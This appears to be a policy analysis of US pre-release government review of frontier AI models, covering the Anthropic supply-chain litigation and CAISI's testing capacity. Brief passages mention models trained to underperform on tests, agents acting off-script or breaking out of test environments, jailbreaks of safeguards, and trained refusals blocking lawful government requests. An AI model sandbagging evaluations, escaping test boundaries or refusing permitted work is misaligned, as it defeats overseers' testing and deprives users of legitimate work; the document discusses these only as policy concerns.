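The wider release took 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). OpenAI then said it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Fortune (2026), and opened the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had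 made changes during the talks but did not describe them.

Whether the review stayed within 30 days depends on when it began. It lasted less than two weeks if counted from the preview on 26 June, but about six weeks if counted from the first demonstrations in late May. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the episode left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it expires.

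### The unpublished August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also did not disclose the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A White House official said that the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

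Many claims about the framework are actually about the order or GPT-5.6, which came before it. The table separates the kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Developers may choose whether to take part | Text of the order |
| Officials can have access for up to 30 days before other partners | Text of the order |
| The tests measure hacking ability | Text of the order |
| The agencies finished the framework on time | An unnamed White House official, cited by Stanciuc |
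| OpenAI took Astra through a voluntary review | Altman, speaking publicly |
| Officials approve customers one by one | Altman's memo on GPT-5.6, known through the press and written before the framework |
| The threshold, the tests and the start date | Undisclosed |

As of early December, there were no reports that the framework had been published or revised. In October, Conner listed who has access to the framework as one of the open questions. Two later documents are easy to confuse with it. On 16 October, NIST (the standards institute that houses CAISSI), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. These practices, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, cover preparing for and responding to incidents and don't set conditions for a release. The other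 document, the White House Accord, whose signers met officials on 3 December, covers companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

Only the order is public, so a developer outside the talks can't learn from the text how officials would treat its next model and has to look at how they treated earlier ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first major launch after the framework was finished. On 2 September, the day before the release, Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick, whose department had taken a competitor's model off the market in June, was interviewing him on stage, so Altman was unlikely to complain about the review.

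A full 30 days of access before launch would have begun on 4 August, one day after the White House announced that the framework was ready. OpenAI did not warn the public that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. Altman's remark does not establish whether officials got the model almost as soon as the framework existed, started earlier under some other arrangement, or took less than the full 30 days to review it.

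It is unclear what the government tested in Astra or whether it asked for limits. OpenAI said the limits it announced came from its own policy. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company had slowed the release to add safety tests. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

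That was a shorter wait than the 13 days between the preview and public release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous. One possible reason is better safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol and can refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems flag as risky. Another is that officials tested Astra before the launch this time, which was the purpose of the order.

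Google had a different route to government testing through an agreement that Google DeepMind signed in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreement predates the order, and Google could have used it to have Gemini 4 Argon tested, which it announced on 30 September. Such testing doesn't require the NSA to designate a model as covered, and it gives officials no role in choosing customers.

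### What a refusal would cost

Legally, a developer can refuse the review without violating the order. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not have created a mandatory permit without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress, and predicts that courts would immediately block any attempt. De Mooy also thinks the government has no power to make companies hand over their models unless it uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

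Lutnick instead used an export letter to take Fable 5 off the market, and no court ruled on the letter while it was in force. It arrived on the day Amodei resisted a request to withdraw the model, which is the closest thing to a refusal on record. Two weeks later, a short delay with access for 20 customers was plainly better for OpenAI than an indefinite shutdown.

Conner makes the strongest version of this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer, and that officials' influence over the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it amounts to a licence. The Center often opposes the administration, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics, and Conner accepts that another administration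 might legitimately have acted against Mythos too.

A White House official described the administration's role differently, telling CNN that it continues "to collaborate with frontier AI labs to develop shared approaches" to the problems of scaling the technology. Axios' source denied that the government was suddenly exerting more control and said of the limits on GPT-5.6: "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." That implies any model as capable as Mythos will get the same treatment, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary review.

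Fortune (2026) noted on 26 June that OpenAI contrasted its own voluntary position with Anthropic's. OpenAI may well have chosen to share its model with officials, but it accepted the limits on customers because the government asked. It was already showing officials the model before the export order, so it evidently saw some benefit in doing so. Its announcement also justified a phased release on the grounds that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, but Altman posted that the company was launching a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

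Anthropic has even less choice, because when Fable 5 returned, it promised, among other things, to give the government early access to its future models. Keeping its existing products on sale therefore depends on accepting something very close to the voluntary review.

Developers might also want a review for commercial reasons. De Mooy suggests that the government could let companies advertise that a model had completed it, which a bank or hospital choosing a supplier might value. This would give developers an incentive without threatening them. The government could also make its claim that the review is voluntary more believable by promising that Commerce won't send an export letter just because a developer declined a review or a request for limits. It could still act on evidence of a specific danger.

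A review before launch, even one done under pressure, is less disruptive than the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called that order an arbitrary form of licensing, imposed after release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds. With GPT-5.6, officials intervened before customers had built their work around the model, and CAISI tested it, but there was still no published threshold.

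### One agency sets the test and marks it

The result of a review depends partly on how good the NSA's judgement is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

Testers can easily miss some of a model's abilities, as Anthropic's early evaluations showed. If NSA testers made the same mistake, they could leave a dangerous model off the covered list and never find out. The director must consult other officials, who might notice the mistake, but they belong to the same administration and don't have to approve the result.

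The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for government sponsors under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

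This would fix only part of the problem. The centres the Federation names already work under contract for the Department of War, the NSA's parent department. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so of the agency they were checking. They could still catch technical errors, which is the Federation's main concern, but they would be less likely to challenge the department when it had a strong interest in the outcome, such as whether to delay a model that its hackers wanted to use first.

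The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would also take time, but considers this manageable because the contracts, staff and buildings already exist. The centres may be more useful checking the benchmark itself between launches, because an assessor that starts only when a model arrives has at most 30 days and has to share them with the NSA.

### Choosing the trusted partners

The list of trusted partners may matter more to most organisations than the benchmark. A company on the list can check its systems for flaws using a model its competitors can't use yet. The government has published no criteria for joining the list. De Mooy counted about 100 organisations with access in early August and called the arrangement industrial policy without accountability. She expects researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate.

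Conner worries that political favouritism could lead officials to secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nothing in the published text would prevent it or require anyone to disclose it.

Under the Federation's second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Qualifying functions might include running a water system or maintaining software that many hospitals use. An applicant could check whether it qualified and complain if it was rejected while a similar organisation was accepted. NIST could start with the rural hospitals, community banks and utilities named in Section 2 of the order.

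Published criteria would not settle every case. Many thousands of organisations could meet them, and if only 20 could have the model in the first week, officials would still have to rank the applicants. A small utility may also lack the staff to use a powerful model safely, so giving access to the company that maintains its software could protect it better. But a government that helps to choose partners has a stronger duty to explain its choices than Anthropic had in April, and the order doesn't require the government to explain them.

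### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the tests. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay under the threshold. Some tasks may involve real flaws that nobody has fixed. A foreign service could also learn from the threshold which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult. Secrecy also affects who can run the tests. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, as reported in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

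De Mooy agrees that pre-release review is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have handled the same problem for decades. The government published the encryption strength, in bits, that brought a product under export control, and kept its assessment methods secret. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials would attack the product.

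AI has no measure as convenient as the length of an encryption key. Some laws and bills instead set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and was 10²⁶ in California's failed bill SB 1047. A developer can calculate this amount before training begins, but it is a weak guide to hacking ability, and later training can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. De Mooy would therefore use a published number only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then rely on tests of dangerous abilities.

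She would also publish the kinds of capabilities that trigger a review, set a maximum length for reviews, and let the developer release the model if the government missed the deadline. To hold a model back for longer, officials would have to cite a legal power and give reasons. The developer would get a written explanation, redacted where national security required it, and could appeal to another authority. Each year the public would learn how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and none of these disclosures would reveal test questions.

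She acknowledges that her proposals leave a gap, because the review covers one model at a time and some dangers come from many agents working together with tools and access to other systems. The NSA could score a model accurately and still miss what hundreds of copies would do if a customer let them share information and divide up a task.

A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would keep the NSA as examiner but no longer let developers decline the review. Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release or after a substantial change, and the review would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons as well as hacking. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before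 release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. OpenAI had no such deadline in June, when it was waiting for approval under an officially voluntary system.

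## Who decides what the military may do with a model?

In June, officials thought Anthropic's restrictions on the public were too weak. Four months earlier, the Department of War had tried to get the company to remove its restrictions on the military. The department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. When the talks failed, the department used two statutes to exclude the company from defence work as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California struck down the exclusion under one statute in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other in September.

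### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other companies' platforms. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of which is undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

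The military's terms for using Claude were looser than the public's. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike. If Claude only suggested the target and an officer decided whether to fire, that description wouldn't apply.

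In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Amodei gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million people. Its analysts might have time to follow a few dozen, while a model could profile everyone without breaking any rule written with human analysts in mind. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

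Officials objected to a company limiting the military more than the law does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would reasonably object to having to phone a supplier during an operation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

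This is a strong argument about accountability, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It is a less convincing answer to Amodei's point about reliability, because a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do safely. It also leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, at least at first, and a court may never learn about a secret surveillance programme.

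On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 pm on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

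Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from department systems within 180 days.

### Two statutes and two courts

Each statute lets the department exclude a technology supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth signed two letters on the same day, one under each law. Congress requires challenges to designations under the broader law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, the president's order, and Hegseth's announcement in an ordinary lawsuit in San Francisco.

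| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Department of War, for sensitive national security systems | Federal agencies generally, for information technology |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | That the adversary may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system | That the person may sabotage a product, maliciously alter it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
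| Main conditions | The exclusion is necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Hearing for the supplier | None required beforehand by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Result | Judge Lin set it aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September, by two to one |

The courts had already reached different results in the spring. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation, without deciding whether it was legal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

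### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. The statute is about adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion.

She also found little evidence of a technical threat. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. Anthropic can only supply a new one, which cloud companies and the department test first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

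On the remaining question, trust, Michael had complained in his memo that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had denounced its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted, because officials had not shown that the matter was too urgent for one.

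The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin didn't accept this, partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly train its views into a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have removed the risk.

Lin accepted that the department can choose any supplier it likes, and she did not order it to buy Claude. She objected that it had gone beyond ending a contract. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, for example, would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for an airline's order because the manufacturer also built fighters.

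### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the other designation. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Katsas therefore concluded that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

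Central to his reasoning was the finding, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". That worry is compatible with Anthropic's evidence that it can't alter a deployed model, because the danger would come from the next version.

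The evidence for that danger was fairly weak. In the one refusal that Lin's order describes in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use, but Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas had a stronger argument about future models, because testers can't try every situation that might arise in a war and could miss a rare refusal.

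Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713 must mean something malicious, since it comes after sabotage and malicious alteration. Katsas disagreed and read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the statute concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives.

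The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which supports Katsas's reading. But if "manipulate" means arrange or control, every manufacturer manipulates its own products, and the word "otherwise" suggests that Congress meant something closer to sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary although Congress's own statements about the law pointed to a different kind of threat.

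Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She thought Congress was concerned about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Because she would have struck down the designation on this ground, she did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. The Clearinghouse's summary mistakenly reports that she found Anthropic fit the definition.

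Katsas rejected the complaint about the lack of a hearing because the department had promptly explained its decision and then let Anthropic contest it. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. A hearing after the decision helps a supplier less, because customers may have left by then and officials have already publicly committed themselves.

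### How both rulings can stand

The two statutes have different wording, so the rulings don't conflict. One refers to an "adversary", which may not include a domestic company with good intentions, while the other refers to "any person", which certainly does. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

The courts disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's account, in which the department kept negotiating even though Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and Amodei had published a long essay on AI weapons in January. In that account, the department acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Lin pointed out that the private talks had stayed respectful and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement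 was in the press.

The timing can't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's threat two days earlier supports Katsas, since he tied it to the contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists the company's conduct in the press among the factors that raised the risk. Probably both motives played a part. If so, the burden of proof matters a great deal, because Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same steps without the criticism, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the criticism had caused the exclusion. Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which were much angrier than the formal documents.

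The military can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling lifted the wider bans. The aircraft manufacturer can use Claude for the airline's order but may have to stop using it on the fighter contract. It is less clear whether the manufacturer can use Claude in its payroll system. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that contractors will have to decide on such administrative uses case by case.

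On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the court had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November and denied that the case raised any broadly significant legal question. That denial is hard to accept, because the ruling was divided and concerned a power that Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes as rarely used.

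Full courts seldom rehear cases. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If it refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

### The lawful-use clause and Anthropic's rivals

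Hegseth had made the disputed term a general rule before the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a memorandum of 9 January, he instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He presented this as a matter of principle, under a heading that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". A developer that wants to sell to the military must therefore accept the clause or persuade the department to make an exception.

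Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. Hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the military. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the agreement included a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater", and he accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. His description is not good evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing.

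His criticism does point to a difficulty with combining a safety layer and a lawful-use clause. If the layer blocks something lawful that the military wants to do, the supplier is imposing the kind of limit that got Anthropic excluded. If the layer never blocks lawful uses, it adds no protection in the cases Anthropic was worried about, where surveillance might be legal but still excessive. It could still catch errors or stop an individual user from breaking the law, but whether it does more than that depends on who can switch it off.

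Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it at the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage the people who know the technology best from discussing its dangers. Their employers still had a strong commercial reason to accept the department's terms, because refusing might lead to large losses. Anthropic told the California court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

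### Safeguards in a model sold to the state

Katsas reads "manipulate" to include a supplier training its product to refuse certain tasks. That reading could cover safeguards the department has never objected to. For example, his opinion mentions that Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which is also a deliberate design choice that stops the model from performing a function.

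Before excluding a supplier over a safeguard, an agency must still find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if the definition covers almost any restriction, a supplier's protection depends on how strictly courts review those findings. Lin found nothing in the California record about the alternatives the department had considered. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit quickly dismissed Anthropic's objection on this point.

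The department had at least one obvious alternative, which was to end its own agreement, accept Amodei's offer of help with the transition, and buy from someone else. The best reply is that this would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply. That would have required changing many separate contracts, whereas a designation covers them all at once. This is a good reason to want a broad power, but it less clearly justifies using that power without a hearing.

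The effect on a safeguard depends on how it works. The table applies the majority's reasoning to four kinds.

| Safeguard | What it does to a lawful request | Likely position under the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal trained into the model | The model declines | Most exposed, because the supplier has shaped the product to withhold a function |
| Classifier that blocks requests | The request never gets an answer | Also exposed, though less so if the department can switch the classifier off |
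| Monitoring that only keeps records | Nothing | Fairly safe. Claude Gov has monitoring of this kind, and Anthropic can't see the results |
| Contract term with no technical enforcement | Nothing, unless the department chooses to comply | Uncertain, because the judges treated Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a sign of how it might train later models |

The uncertainty about contract terms gives suppliers an incentive to hide what their models will refuse to do. Anthropic stated its limits openly and explained its reasons, and this became part of the evidence against it. A company that accepted every term and kept quiet about its model's trained refusals would attract less suspicion, even though its model might be more likely to surprise a commander. A military that wants dependable models should want suppliers to disclose every refusal they know of.

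A better arrangement would protect developers that disclose refusals in advance. The developer would list the tasks its model is likely to refuse, and the department would test the model and record in the contract which refusals it accepts. The department could later treat a refusal the developer had hidden as a supply-chain risk, but not one on the list. The department already tests models before using them, so this would mainly require an agreed list. It would not have resolved the dispute over autonomous weapons, because the two sides understood each other and still disagreed.

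Outside AI, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. A court could probably distinguish that case, because the company would be withholding a service rather than altering a technology product. The firm's other example, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off access over an unpaid bill, is harder to distinguish because the provider would be denying the government the use of an information system. Henderson said such suppliers face a choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat".

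### Too restrictive in February, too permissive in June

The government excluded Anthropic from defence work over restrictions on Claude, then took Fable 5 off the market because a restriction on public use could be bypassed. These decisions look inconsistent, and critics of the administration can reasonably ask what a developer is supposed to do.

The best reply is that the two decisions concerned different users. A government can want its own forces to have a weapon without the manufacturer's limits while wanting strict controls on everyone else's access. States treat explosives this way, and few people find that contradictory. The principle in both cases would be that public officials decide who may use a dangerous ability and for what. Developers can also give different customers different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov and later with Mythos 5.

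This answers the charge about restrictions quite well, but it is less successful with officials' claims about Anthropic itself. If the company might sabotage its own software, as Michael's memo suggested, the department should not have been close to a deal with it on 4 March. Hegseth's threat in February to declare it essential to national security also made little sense. Lin also cited reports that the department's own NSA was using Mythos Preview by April.

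The government could reply that an army can depend on a product while distrusting its supplier, and that the more it depends on the product, the more an interruption would hurt. That would explain both the threat to compel Anthropic and the months allowed for the transition. But the fear is then that a supplier will insist on its terms at a bad moment, which is a serious problem for a military but a more ordinary one than sabotage. Buyers usually deal with it through contracts, testing and a second supplier.

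By the end of June, the Commerce Department had let Fable 5 return, partly because Anthropic had promised to report problems. Less than a month earlier, the Department of War had reaffirmed that the company was a supply-chain risk. The two departments had different responsibilities, but Anthropic's promises gave little assurance unless officials trusted the company to report honestly on its own models.

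## Who tests models for the government, and how well can they do it?

Officials need to rely less on a developer's reports if they can test its models themselves. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does this under voluntary agreements with developers, and the NSA runs a classified test of hacking ability. But CAISSI has little money and no permanent director, and it no longer publishes its results. Outsiders can't judge the NSA's work because its test and scores are secret. Several newer bodies also deal with developers, and the largest companies have promised to hire their own auditors.

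### What an evaluation involves

A thorough evaluation needs two versions of a model. The developer removes or reduces the safeguards in one, so that testers can see what the model can do. The other is the version customers will get, which testers use normally and then try to jailbreak.

Suppose testers give a model ten hacking tasks. Without safeguards, it completes eight. With safeguards, it completes none at first, but five after the testers spend a week looking for jailbreaks. Someone who stole the weights could therefore use the model to complete eight of the tasks, a determined attacker with an account could complete five, and an ordinary customer could complete none. Officials and a developer could agree on these numbers and still disagree about which one to base a release decision on, much as they did over Fable 5.

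Scoring the tasks is harder when a model works as an agent, taking many steps without supervision. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so testers could miss a serious mistake along the way. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If a hacking test checked only whether a model completed the simulated attack, testers could miss that it also broke into a computer outside the test.

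Test results also depend on chance. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, the model completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Testers would need about 80 attempts to narrow that to ten percentage points either way, and each attempt at a long attack takes a lot of computing power. A 30-day review may therefore be long enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but not to measure how reliably it can do it.

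The testers write a report, but they usually don't decide what happens next. CAISSI can advise a developer to improve a classifier or delay a launch, and the developer can ignore the advice. The NSA's findings matter more because its director decides which models count as covered. Even if a model is covered, section 3 of Executive Order 14409 doesn't let anyone block its release.

### What classified knowledge adds

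Some dangers are hard to measure without secret information. Someone has to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct, and most of the people who can do that hold security clearances. The NSA knows which hacking attacks have beaten real defences, and it could build a test network with realistic defenders, which UK AISI's simulation lacked.

Nobody outside the agencies can repeat a classified test, and a developer told only the result can't work out what to fix. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, so it can't reveal much about those risks.

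Testers can sometimes stop developers from training on test questions without classifying the test. ExecutiveGov reports that in July NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, launched a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data (test material that testers keep to themselves). Testers could publish the method and scores but withhold the questions. This would work for many tests of coding or reasoning, but less well where the score itself might help an enemy or where the test requires real flaws that nobody has fixed.

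### From Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST in 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving it access to their models before and after release. President Trump later revoked Biden's main AI order, and in June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. The centre kept testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well.

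The administration then set up its own pre-release review in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", Newsday reported. His criticism is fair for the review as a whole but less fair to CAISI, which had survived and was still evaluating unreleased models.

Its budget is a more serious problem. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, UK AISI. Assuming each specialist costs $400,000 a year, the centre's whole budget would pay for 25 of them, leaving nothing for computing power. Anthropic promised in June to provide computing power for government testing, which helps but also makes the testers depend on a company they are supposed to examine. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

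The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, and his replacement resigned within a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, on top of his main job. Staff have also left, according to the Associated Press. These departures probably harm a testing body more than they would most offices, because the best tests depend on a few people who know how to draw out a model's full abilities, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

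In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, and in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI still publishes guidance for developers, including the incident practices it wrote with the NSA and CISA in October. But guidance cannot replace test results, which could have settled what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

### An informal line to the White House

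In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A plan to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House had been reported in October. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that the administration will politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. A tester who finds a serious problem a week before a major launch might face pressure from people who want the launch to go ahead. Testers could also face pressure to be harsh, since the administration has quarrelled with Anthropic and might welcome a damaging finding about its next model.

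Others think that CAISI would gain prominence, and perhaps funding, by working more closely with the president. Its minor role in June supports this view. White House staff and the Treasury Secretary dealt with Fable 5, although CAISI had the most relevant staff in the Commerce Department. If a CAISI tester had been present on 12 June, they could have asked whether weaker models could do the same thing.

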